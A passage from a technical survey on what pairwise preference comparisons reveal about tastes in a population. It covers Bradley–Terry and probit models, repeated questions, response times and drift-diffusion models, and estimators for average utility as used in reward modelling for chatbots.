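With more features, the overlap is narrow in one direction but long in the others, so the proof is harder. Ge and colleagues show that single comparisons determine the population average of every polynomial in θ whose terms all have odd degree. A term of even degree is the product of two terms of odd degree, and two answers from the same person determine the population average of that product. Together these averages determine the whole distribution.

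This is consistent with the earlier finding that asking someone the same question twice determines only two moments of their choice probability, because Ge and colleagues ask about different pairs and their linear model connects the answers. They assume noise-free answers in the main argument but state that the results for several comparisons per person extend to Bradley–Terry answers. Their assumption that everyone's feature weights have length 1 is stronger than it may look, because it fixes the overall strength of each person's preferences. Noise-free choices could never reveal that strength.

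A single question can also be enough if it asks about strength of preference. Ge and colleagues consider a question that a person answers "yes" only if their utility for x exceeds their utility for y by more than a threshold. For almost every threshold between 0 and 1, one such answer per person determines the whole distribution. Opposite tastes no longer cancel, because someone who doesn't strongly prefer x to y need not strongly prefer y to x. The analyst must be able to control both the size and the direction of the feature difference.

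Pairwise win rates can also fail to reveal correlation between utilities. In the example of the car and the two buses, suppose a commuter's momentary values for the red bus and the blue bus rise and fall almost exactly together. All three pairwise win rates can be one half, as they would be if the three values were independent. But when all three vehicles are available, the commuter chooses the car about half the time if the bus values move together, and a third of the time if all three values are independent.

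When utilities over n options are jointly normal, pairwise choices depend on n − 1 gaps in average utility and on the variance of the gap for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, minus one unknown because the scale of utility is arbitrary. This leaves n − 2 more unknowns than win rates, so pairwise choices can't determine them all when there are three or more options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of three are sufficient, and give a computationally efficient estimator with finite-sample guarantees.

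### Why the results for anonymous comparisons do not conflict

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can identify a mixture of exactly two types, except for a set of mixtures of measure zero. Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of tastes and require identification without exception, so a single counterexample is enough to prove that it fails. Their counterexample, two equally common types with opposite utilities, is one of the exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, so the two results are consistent.

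If the distribution of tastes is unrestricted, however, it cannot always be recovered, even if we ignore exceptional cases. Suppose feature weights follow a normal distribution, so that every taste and its opposite are present. We can take a small, equal number of people from around a taste θ and its opposite −θ, and move them in equal numbers to around another taste and its opposite, without changing any pairwise win rate. This works for any distribution with enough opposite tastes, whereas two types chosen at random are almost never exact opposites.

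In the setting of Ge and colleagues, single comparisons determine only how much more common each taste is than its opposite. If no two people have opposite tastes, these differences give the full distribution, so one comparison per person is enough. This assumption might be realistic for people who broadly agree about what makes a good answer and differ only in emphasis. It is less plausible for politics, or for whether a reply should be brief or detailed.

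### How large a sample?

All these uniqueness results assume unlimited data. Ge and colleagues also prove that the number of people needed to estimate any given moment grows only polynomially with the number of features d and the required precision.

The formula for the average taste suggests a simple estimator. Each person answers a yes-or-no question about a random direction q, and we record q for "yes" and zero for "no". We then average over people and divide by a known constant c_d. This constant is at least 1/√(2πd), so the estimate from N people has a root-mean-square error of at most √(πd/N). With 100 features, about 31,000 people are enough for an error of 0.1, on a scale where each person's taste vector has length 1.

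The corresponding estimator for the second moment, which shows how tastes vary and which of them go together, uses two answers per person and divides by c_d². The same calculation bounds its error by πd/√N, so with 100 features the bound reaches 0.1 at about 10 million people. A better estimator might need far fewer, and a sharper analysis might show that this one does too. Still, adding a second question is a much easier way to change what the data can determine in principle than to get an accurate estimate.

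Both calculations assume that the analyst can ask about any direction. For a language model, the analyst must produce two responses that differ in exactly the chosen combination of features, which Ge and colleagues leave as an engineering problem. If the available responses never differ along some direction, the analyst cannot learn how tastes vary along it, however many people they ask or questions they use.

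## How do noisy choices show the strength of one person's preference?

A utility gap is meant to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. For a single person who faces the same choice many times, we can calculate it directly. If x wins a share p of the choices, the Bradley–Terry formula p = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) rearranges to

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

The gap is the log-odds divided by β. Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over milk 75% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, and log 9 is twice log 3, so the first gap is twice the second. This ratio holds for any β shared by both pairs. The gaps are 2.2 and 1.1 if β = 1, but 0.22 and 0.11 if β = 10.

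A person who chooses without noise picks tea every time, whether the gap is 0.01 or 1. At β = 10, the person would pick tea 52.5% of the time with the smaller gap and 99.995% of the time with the larger one. Choices show how strong a preference is only because noise reverses weak preferences more often than strong ones.

### The best amount of noise

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. To calculate it for the gap d = u(x) − u(y), let Y be 1 if the person chooses x and 0 if they choose y. The log-likelihood of one choice is Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to d is β(Y − p). The Fisher information is the variance of this derivative:

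β²p(1 − p).

After n independent choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/(β√(np(1 − p))).

Raising β has two opposite effects here. It makes the choice probability respond more sharply to the gap, but it also pushes p towards 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) vanishes. To find the best balance for a given gap, divide the gap's size by its standard error. With t = β|d|, the result is

√n · t√(p(1 − p)).

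This expression peaks when t(2p − 1) = 2, where p is the win rate of the better option. That happens at t ≈ 2.4, when the better option wins about 92% of the time.

The table shows how many choices a person must make for the standard error to fall to a tenth of the gap, when the gap is 0.5.

| β | Better option wins | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 2 | 73% | 510 |
| 4.8 | 92% | 230 |
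| 10 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because we should expect just one upset in 22,000 choices. But the peak is fairly flat, so any win rate between about 82% and 97% requires less than a third more choices than the optimum.

An analyst can rarely set a person's β but can often choose which options to compare. In the last row, t is 10. Three evenly spaced intermediate options would split that gap into four steps with t = 2.5 each. Estimating each step and adding the results would take about 230 choices in total instead of 22,000. This only works if log-odds add along the chain. Even 230 choices is a lot to ask of one person, who may get bored or start repeating earlier answers.

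### Estimates near certainty are fragile

When p is close to 1, a small error in the win rate causes a large error in the estimated gap. With β = 1, raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. If the true rate is 99%, 100 choices have a 37% chance of containing no upsets, in which case the estimated gap is infinite.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example of how such errors spread to other pairs. In a dataset, option a beats c in 99% of choices and c beats b in 2%, which implies that a beats b 67% of the time. Two models trained on this dataset both learn the rate for c over b correctly, but one learns the rate for a over c as 99.99% and the other as 98.01%. The first model then predicts that a will beat b 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%.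 (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

Both a and b beat c by a wide margin, so the prediction for a against b is a small difference between two large numbers. The log-odds are 4.6 for a over c and 3.9 for b over c, a difference of 0.7. Training errors change the 4.6 to 9.2 in one model and to 3.9 in the other.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same problem arises with any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing curve in place of the logistic one. They also derive a formula for the size of the sensitive region in the Bradley–Terry model. By that formula, for about 7% of all possible combinations of two win rates, the predicted rate changes more than twice as fast as the rate that feeds into it, and for 0.3% it changes more than ten times as fast. These figures treat every combination as equally likely. A dataset that mostly compares good answers with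 obviously bad ones would contain a much larger fraction of sensitive cases.

### When does choice frequency define a utility?

Using people's inconsistency to measure a psychological quantity is older than the Bradley–Terry model. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that people reliably detect. Thurstone's 1927 model extended the approach to things with no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting. It places two specimens close together if the same judge often gives different answers about which is better.

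In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which choice frequencies define a utility in this way. Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, states three. The balance condition is that p(a ≻ b) + p(b ≻ a) = 1. Solvability requires a rich set of options: if a beats b at a rate of at least y and beats c at a rate of at most y, there must be some option that a beats at a rate of exactly y. The quadruple condition is that

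p(a ≻ b) ≥ p(c ≻ d) exactly when p(a ≻ c) ≥ p(b ≻ d).

For example, if tea beats coffee at least as often as milk beats water, then tea must beat milk at least as often as coffee beats water. This is because adding u(coffee) − u(milk) to both sides of u(tea) − u(coffee) ≥ u(milk) − u(water) gives u(tea) − u(milk) ≥ u(coffee) − u(water).

The three conditions hold if and only if p(a ≻ b) = F(u(a) − u(b)) for some utility u and some continuous, strictly increasing, symmetric curve F. The utility is cardinal, meaning that only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. F is also unique once the unit is chosen. If the set of options is rich enough, the choice frequencies therefore determine F, and an analyst doesn't have to assume that it is logistic.

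### How much depends on the curve?

With only a few options, solvability fails, and several curves may fit the same data. Halpern and colleagues call F the link function. It is the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model and the cumulative normal curve in Thurstone's model, also called the probit model.

At p = 0.75, the gap is 1.10 in the logit model and 0.67 in the probit model. At p = 0.99, the gaps are 4.60 and 2.33, respectively. The two models use different units, so it is fairer to compare ratios of gaps. The table scales the gap at p = 0.75 to 1 in both models.

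| Win rate | Gap, logit | Gap, probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 0.999 | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The logit and probit models give similar estimates of preference strength for win rates up to about 90%. Above that, the logit model gives considerably higher estimates.

A chain of options can show which curve is right, which more data on a single pair cannot do. If x beats m 75% of the time and m beats z 75% of the time, x should beat z 90.0% of the time under logit and 91.1% under probit. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 2,800 comparisons of x with z, even if the other two rates were known exactly. A longer chain makes the difference easier to detect. If each option in a four-step chain beats the next 75% of the time, the last option should beat the first 1.2% of the time under logit and 0.35%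 under probit, and about 630 comparisons of those two options would be enough.

Even if we know F, reading strength from differences in utility is partly a convention. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call such a utility "relatively cardinal", because it is unique only if we insist on comparing differences. We could instead replace u with e^u, the weight in the older Bradley–Terry formula, and compare ratios. If water, milk and tea have weights of 1, 3 and 9, the steps from water to milk and from milk to tea are equal on the utility scale, but the second is three times as large on the weight scale. Both scales give the same choice probabilities. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this prevents a utility from representing strength of preference, but using differences still needs a justification.

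### Strong preferences or easy comparisons?

A person may choose consistently because they care a lot, or because the options are easy to compare. Baccelli and Mongin recount an example that the statistician Leonard Savage sent to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the better bicycle. But he never hesitates between the two bicycles.

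If "slightly" means 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better bicycle will beat the ordinary one only 60% of the time, but it actually wins every time. The probit model gives the same figure to the nearest percentage point. If the boy were exactly indifferent between the pony and the ordinary bicycle, the two would have the same utility, so the better bicycle would have to beat both equally often, whatever the link function.

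One explanation is correlated errors, as with the red and blue buses. The errors for the two bicycles nearly cancel when the boy compares them, while the pony's don't. In effect, each pair of options has its own inverse temperature:

p(x ≻ y) = σ(β_xy(u(x) − u(y))).

A high win rate could then mean a large gap or an easy comparison.

This matters when we estimate how much people's mistakes harm them. Si gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in price, covered services and choice of doctors. Someone might choose almost at random between two plans even though one is much better for them. An analyst who assumes that near-random choice means the plans are almost equally good for that person would underestimate the harm from choosing the worse one.

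There is good evidence that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, if the options are of the same kind. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes an experiment, published by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee in 1951, in which people accepted or declined bets. Mosteller and Nogee estimated utilities from the bets that people accepted about half the time. In the bets not used for the estimation, people chose the option with the higher utility more often as the utility difference grew. J. F. Dashiell had found a similar pattern in 1937 for favourite colours, using people's ratings to measure the differences. But Mosteller and Nogee's decisions all had the same format, and Dashiell's were all about colours, so neither result shows that the same choice frequency means the same strength of preference for a pony and a bicycle as for two bicycles.

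The best test of comparison difficulty needs questions with a known right answer. Si describes a 2023 study in which Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value. If people make more errors on some pairs than on others with the same difference in expected value, those pairs must be harder to compare. Tastes have no right answer, so researchers usually look for violations of a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a should beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. In pooled data, however, a violation may come from disagreement between people, which was the better explanation for Si's two datasets.

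Baccelli and Mongin have a further objection, which applies even when a utility fits the choice frequencies perfectly. Debreu's conditions are about choice frequencies, not strength of preference, so the utility they produce represents frequencies. Interpreting differences in utility as strengths of preference takes an extra assumption. Baccelli and Mongin also find it odd to assume that people have a precise ordering of strengths when random choice models were designed for people who make mistakes or lack a fixed ordering.

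They prefer a method that Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested in 1955, which works without noise. Suppose someone owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and we ask whether they would rather trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If they pick the first trade, they value going from toaster to waffle iron more than going from waxer to blender. This assumes that the value of each appliance doesn't depend on what else they own. In 1965 Luce and Suppes wrote that they knew of no experiment using the method.

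### Response times as a second signal

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect when people judged which of two numbers was larger, picked favourite colours, and chose between lotteries. Even one slow decision therefore suggests that the person's preference is weak.

The published version of *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer et al., 2021) shows that response times can replace assumptions about the noise. Choices alone don't reveal even the direction of a preference if the noise can have any shape. Suppose a person's momentary gap between x and y is +1 on 70% of occasions and −3 on the other 30%. They choose x 70% of the time, but the average gap is −0.2, in favour of y. Response times reveal the problem because larger gaps produce faster choices, so the person chooses y faster than x.

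The general condition compares the two options at every point in time. Let F_x(t) be the share of x choices that the person has made by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. If

(1 − p)F_y(t) ≤ pF_x(t) for all t,

then u(x) is at least u(y), whatever the shape of the noise. In words, however early we stop the clock, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y by then.

The proof is short if response time depends only on the size of the momentary gap V and falls as that size grows. The choices made by time t are then those in which |V| exceeds some cutoff g, so the condition becomes P(V > g) ≥ P(V < −g) for every g. Integrating the difference between the two sides over all positive g gives the average of V, which therefore can't be negative.

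If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of two gaps is larger. Let m > 0 be the average gap between z and x, so that z wins with probability p > ½. By symmetry, V is above 2m as often as it is below 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. The fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the z choices are therefore those with V above 2m, and the slowest of these takes as long as a choice with a gap of exactly 2m. This is the 25th percentile of the response times for z if z wins 80% of the time, and the 67th if z wins 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that comparing these percentiles ranks the gaps correctly, and warn that comparing means or medians may not.

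This could help with Savage's pony, since the percentile depends on the average gap, not on how much the momentary gap varies. But the method assumes that the same momentary gap leads to the same decision time for any pair of options. If people need longer to weigh a pony against a bicycle than to compare two bicycles, a slow choice may again reflect a hard comparison rather than a weak preference.

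### What a model of deciding adds

To infer the size of a utility gap from response times, we need a model of how people decide. Psychologists most often use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence starts at 0 and wanders randomly, with an average drift per second equal to the utility gap d. The person chooses x when the evidence reaches β/2 and y when it reaches −β/2. The probability of choosing x is then exactly σ(βd), so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times. A large β here means that the person waits for more evidence before deciding.

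The average decision time in this model is β(2p − 1)/(2d). If we score each choice as +1 for x and −1 for y, the average score is 2p − 1, so

average score / average time = 2d/β.

This ratio is proportional to the gap and keeps growing even when p is so close to 1 that choices barely change. In the earlier case with β = 20 and a gap of 0.5, choices alone required about 22,000 repetitions, but about 20 response times give the same precision if the model is exactly right and β is known.

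Choices and response times can also separate the gap from β, which choices alone cannot do. The log-odds give βd and the ratio gives d/β. Suppose two people both choose tea over coffee 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other 3.05. The first has a gap of 1 and β = 2, while the second has a gap of 0.5 and β = 4. This comparison assumes that evidence is equally noisy for both people, so response times don't entirely solve the problem of putting people on a common scale.

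*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds an estimator on the same ratio and proves that it converges at a rate of 1/n for n data points under the drift-diffusion model. It also notes that researchers can recover response times from the time stamps in many existing experiments. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies a drift-diffusion model to reward learning but assumes that everyone shares one reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and gives each person their own drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must infer the reward function of a new type of person from a few examples in its input. It proves that binary choices alone are not always enough for this, and that adding response times removes this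 limitation.

All of this depends on measuring the time spent deciding. If reading two chatbot answers takes 10 seconds and deciding takes 1, doubling a large gap cuts the total from 11 seconds to about 10.5. Differences in reading speed or answer length could easily hide that half-second difference. Extended versions of the drift-diffusion model include the time people need to take in the options, but the analyst must then estimate it.

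Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to avoid the problem by using only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator. Their method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give larger utility gaps to the faster ones. The ranking follows a Plackett–Luce model, with each comparison scored by its utility gap. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

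On synthetic data, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues gave each simulated group its own speed, and a control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in the times. But the times were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real annotators' times are informative enough. In their language-model experiment, they measured strength of preference by agreement between annotators instead of response times. Agreement is a doubtful substitute in a mixed population, because people may nearly all share a preference that matters little to them, or be divided over one that matters a great deal to both sides.

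## Do pooled comparisons reveal which option has the highest average utility?

Pooled comparisons don't always reveal which of two options has the higher average utility, even with unlimited data. That depends on the sign of the average gap E[d], where d is a person's utility for the first option minus their utility for the second. But pooled comparisons give us E[σ(βd)], the rate at which people choose the first option. Because σ is curved, people can choose the first option more than half the time even when the second has the higher average utility.

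Suppose 10% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 90% prefer B to A by 0.1. A's average utility is then higher by 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| β | A's pooled win rate | B supporters who offset one A supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5002 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.5006 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.493 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.439 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 2.2 |
| No noise | 0.10 | 1 |

A person with gap d moves the pooled rate away from one half in proportion to σ(βd) − ½, and the last column compares this effect for the two groups. B supporters outnumber A supporters nine to one, so A wins most of the pooled comparisons only if an A supporter's effect is more than nine times a B supporter's. This holds for β up to about 1.17.

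When β is small, σ is almost straight over the range of gaps, so a gap ten times as large pushes ten times as hard and the pooled rate follows average utility. When β is large, both groups choose almost without error, so everyone pushes equally hard and the pooled rate counts heads. In between, we can use the earlier expansion for small gaps, with β now written out:

E[σ(βd)] ≈ ½ + βE[d]/4 − β³E[d³]/48.

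Cubing gives large gaps more weight. In the example, E[d³] is about 0.099, ten times the average gap, so the cubic term exceeds the linear term in magnitude once β is above about 1.1.

Adding noise makes pooled comparisons correctly favour A, but the lead is hard to detect. In this population, A's pooled rate never exceeds one half by more than 0.0011. Even at the most favourable β, about 0.65, detecting A's lead at two standard errors would take around 860,000 comparisons.

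Pooled comparisons can also hide larger leads in average utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the largest hidden lead occurs when one group prefers A by the full 1 and everyone else prefers B by the same smaller amount. At β = 5, for example, the pooled comparisons come out even if about 42% prefer A by 1 and 58% prefer B by 0.35, although A leads by 0.21 on average. The largest lead that can stay hidden is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 5, 0.32 at β = 10 and 0.5 in the deterministic limit.

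### Why exact recovery needs a linear link

Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the link function F is linear, pooled win rates can't reliably show which of two options has the higher average utility. At β = 5, the 10%–90% population chooses A 43.9% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone prefers B by 0.049. A has the higher average utility in the first population and B in the second, but anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two populations.

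The same thing happens with any continuous, increasing link that isn't linear. Write G(t) = F(t) − ½. Take a population in which some people prefer A by a and the rest prefer B by b, in the ratio b to a, so that the average gap is zero. The pooled rate then differs from one half by

(bG(a) − aG(b)) / (a + b).

This is zero for every a and b only if G(t)/t is constant, which makes F linear. Otherwise, some population of this kind has a pooled rate below one half, after swapping the names A and B if necessary. A slight increase in a then gives A the higher average utility but leaves the pooled rate below one half. A population in which everyone prefers B by the same, suitably chosen amount has the same pooled rate.

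Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that pooled comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the highest average utility, under any continuous model of choice with at least two options and two types. A link function that is linear for utility gaps between −1 and 1 avoids this problem only if everyone's gap lies within that range, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

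Some other kinds of data do have a linear link. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2011 voting model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for one option with probability equal to their utility for it. Each person's utilities sum to 1, so an option's expected number of votes equals its total utility. An analyst could also try to create a linear link by asking people whether they prefer A to B by more than τ, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 for each person. Someone with a utility gap of d who answers without noise agrees with probability (1 + d)/2, so the share who agree reveals the average gap. But few people could say whether they prefer tea to coffee by more than 0.3 units of utility.

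Linking A and B through a chain of intermediate options also keeps each comparison on the straight part of the curve. Average gaps add along the chain, so we can estimate each small step from its pooled rate and sum the results. Suppose nine options between A and B divide everyone's gap into ten equal steps. At β = 5, the pooled rate at each step is 0.501 in favour of the option nearer A. If we treat the curve as straight, the steps add up to an estimated lead of 0.008 for A, close to the true 0.01. However, we would need about a million comparisons to distinguish this estimate from zero.

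This is why models based on features can do better than the impossibility result suggests. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and co-authors to show that anonymous comparisons can identify the population's average feature weights. The data must include pairs that differ by arbitrarily small amounts in every direction. Such pairs may exist, since two chatbot answers can differ by a single word, but annotators will find them tedious to compare and their choices will be close to coin tosses.

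### How many times must we ask each person?

If each person answered the same question many times, we could calculate each person's utility gap from their log-odds and average the gaps. Aiyer and Shao ask how few repeats are enough. They assume that β is known, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that any two options differ in average utility by at least ε. Each sampled person compares one pair r times, with fresh noise each time, and the number of people can be as large as necessary.

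We saw earlier that r answers per person determine only the first r moments of p, a person's probability of choosing A. This is because the probability of any sequence of r answers is a polynomial in p of degree r. The average gap is the average of

(1/β) log(p/(1 − p)),

which is not a polynomial. If some polynomial of degree r stays close to this curve, we can estimate the polynomial's average from the moments and get close to the average gap.

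To prove the converse lower bound, let E_r be the largest error of the best polynomial of degree r. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations with the same first r moments but average gaps of at least E_r in opposite directions. By a theorem of Chebyshev, the best polynomial's error reaches its full size at r + 2 values of p, alternating between too high and too low. Some set of weights on these values, also alternating in sign, makes every polynomial of degree r or less sum to zero. The positive weights describe one population and the negative weights the other. The two populations then have the same first r moments, but because the errors and weights alternate together, every error adds to the difference between the average gaps. Mixing each population with the mirror image of the other, in which A and B are swapped, makes the gaps equal and opposite.

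Aiyer and Shao also prove that

E_r ≥ 2 tanh(β/4)^k / (βk),

where k is the smallest odd number above r. For fixed β this bound shrinks exponentially in r, so the number of repeats must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε). Their better methods match this rate, which makes the necessary number Θ(log(1/ε)). Each halving of ε therefore adds only a constant number of repeats per person.

The bound is the same for r = 1 and r = 2, because a second answer adds nothing in the worst case. Suppose that β = 5, and that 19.9% of people prefer A by 1 while 80.1% prefer B by 0.1. In a second population, the roles of A and B are reversed. A's average utility is 0.12 higher than B's in the first population and 0.12 lower in the second. In both populations, each option wins half of all choices, and people asked twice repeat their answer equally often. A third answer distinguishes the two populations,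 because 24% of people in the first choose A three times in a row, compared with 19% in the second.

Two answers can still improve an estimate of how large a lead is. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

E[σ(βd)] ≈ σ(βd̄) + ½σ″(βd̄) β²Var(d),

where d̄ is the average gap, and estimate the variance from pairs of answers by the same person. Since σ″ is zero at zero, the correction is smallest for the closest pairs, where it is easiest to pick the wrong option.

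### Estimating the average from a few repeats

The obvious method is to estimate each person's gap by maximum likelihood, cap the estimates at −1 and 1, and average them. This is biased when each person repeats the comparison a finite number of times, r. If someone's true gap is 1, their capped estimate can fall below 1 but never above it, so it is too low on average by an amount of order 1/√r. Suppose that just over a third of people prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 0.5. The cap lowers the first group's average estimate and hardly affects the second group's, which can turn a small lead for A in average utility into an estimated lead for B. Adding more people doesn't correct this. Aiyer and Shao show that capped averaging needs on the order of 1/ε² repeats per person.

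Their better methods rely on the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_{k≥1} (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k.

Here p^k is the probability that a person chooses A k times in a row, which k answers are enough to estimate without bias. One method scores a person who chooses A in w out of r comparisons as

(H_w − H_{r−w})/β, where H_w = 1 + ½ + … + 1/w and H_0 = 0.

Someone who chooses A all four times has infinite estimated log-odds, but their score is only 2.08/β. The expected score is the sum of the first r terms of the series, divided by β, so the only bias comes from the missing terms.

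A randomised version asks most people for only a few comparisons. It draws a number K for each person and asks for K comparisons. The distribution of K is P(K ≥ k) = ρ^(k−1)/k up to a cap of r, where ρ is a constant between σ(β) and 1. The person's score includes the first K terms of the series, each divided by the probability of reaching that term. This division exactly offsets the rarity of long sequences, so the expected score is the same as in the previous method. Statisticians call this technique Russian roulette.

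For both methods, Aiyer and Shao bound the bias by

2σ(β)^(r+1) / (β(r + 1)(1 − σ(β))).

The paper treats β as fixed, but the number of repeats needed for a small bound grows quickly with β. For large β, 1 − σ(β) is about e^(−β), so σ(β)^(r+1) hardly shrinks until r is comparable to e^β. The table gives the number of repeats that brings the bound below 0.01, and the smaller number at which A first leads in expected score in the 10%–90% population.

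| β | Repeats for a bias bound below 0.01 | Repeats that put A ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 400 | 82 |
| 10 | 49,000 | 5,800 |

At β = 10, measuring a strong preference means waiting for mistakes that almost never happen, as we saw for a single person.

Randomisation lowers the average number of answers per person more than the maximum. At β = 10, with the value of ρ that Aiyer and Shao use in their experiments, people would answer about 11 times on average, but about one person in 1,000 would have to answer at least 1,000 times.

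Fewer repeats are enough in principle. The expansion behind the lower bound implies that a polynomial of degree about 150 comes within 0.01 of the log-odds curve at β = 10, so about 150 repeats would be enough. But the resulting scores could vary enormously from person to person, and averaging out that variation might take an impractical number of people. In the deterministic limit, no number of repeats is enough, because each person gives the same answer every time.

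### Experiments with β = 1

Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on simulated populations choosing among five language models. In the hardest population, one group prefers the third model to the fourth by 1, and the other prefers the fourth to the third by 0.49. The table shows how many comparisons per person each method needed to rank all five models correctly, given an unlimited number of people.

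| Smallest lead | Capped averaging | Harmonic scores | Russian roulette, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

This population is nearly the worst case at β = 1, where pooled comparisons can hide a lead of at most 0.02. That is why one comparison was enough to reveal a lead of 0.02 but not a lead of 0.015.

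Aiyer and Shao built another population from about 140,000 votes on LM Arena. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, fitted separate scores to each group, and rescaled the scores into utilities with a smallest lead of 0.005. With the prompts in their actual proportions, capped averaging needed only one comparison. When they reweighted the groups to be as misleading as possible for capped averaging, it needed 96 comparisons, while the harmonic scores needed four.

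This is mildly reassuring about pooled comparisons of real models, but all the experiments set β to 1, where the curve is close to straight. A larger β with the same utilities would make the problem worse. The assumption of unlimited people is also generous. In the reweighted population, with 32 comparisons from each of 100,000 user-task combinations, the harmonic scores produced the correct ranking in only 60% of simulations. With a million combinations, they almost always did.

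### Doing without repeats

Asking each person once can be enough to find the average utility gap if the analyst knows the types. Suppose all types are equally common and one member of each compares A with B. Shirali and colleagues keep only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are the product of the types' separate odds, e^(βΣd), where Σd is the sum of the types' utility gaps. Dividing the log-odds by β and the number of types gives the average gap exactly.

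In the 10%–90% population, a panel would have one A supporter and nine B supporters. At β = 5, unanimous panels correctly favour A by 1.65 to 1, but only about one panel in 4,000 is unanimous, so detecting A's lead at two standard errors would take roughly 270,000 panels. Discarding data in this way is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of the kind they study can learn the best policy only if it ignores every comparison on which the types disagree.

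Another approach is to record how long each decision takes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that this makes the population's average preference identifiable again if each decision follows a drift-diffusion model.

Aouad and colleagues keep ordinary anonymous comparisons and assume that tastes are symmetric. A person's gap is d̄ + e, where e is their deviation from the average, and symmetry means that deviations of +t and −t are equally common. If d̄ is zero, people with opposite deviations cancel out and the pooled rate is one half. Increasing d̄ raises everyone's probability of choosing A, so the pooled rate is above one half exactly when A has the higher average utility, whatever the value of β. They state the symmetry assumption for each option's utility, but the proof requires it for gaps, which is a stronger condition. A mixed logit with normally distributed feature weights satisfies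 this stronger condition.

Under symmetry, then, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. But a standard Bradley–Terry model with a limited set of features can still misrank options, because it is also fitted to the size of each win rate. Suppose half the population has feature weights (2, −1) and half has (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between options are normally distributed, the fit weights each person by the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), so people who choose less decisively count for more. In this example, the fitted direction is about 13 degrees away from the average, towards the second group.

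The sign estimator uses only the direction of each choice. It selects the utilities that agree with the most recorded choices, and under symmetry it finds the right ranking given enough data. When utility is linear in the features, the error in the direction of the average weights shrinks like n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. For methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes, convergence usually slows much more as the number of features grows. Maximising agreement exactly is NP-hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen during training.

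They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. To simulate each person, they gave a language model a summary of a real person's survey answers and extracted the probability that this person would prefer each chatbot answer. The estimator reduced the angle between the fitted and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs that it ranked differently from the true average utility fell from 12% to 8%. The estimator also beat a method that linked each person's answers and sorted people into two, three or five types.

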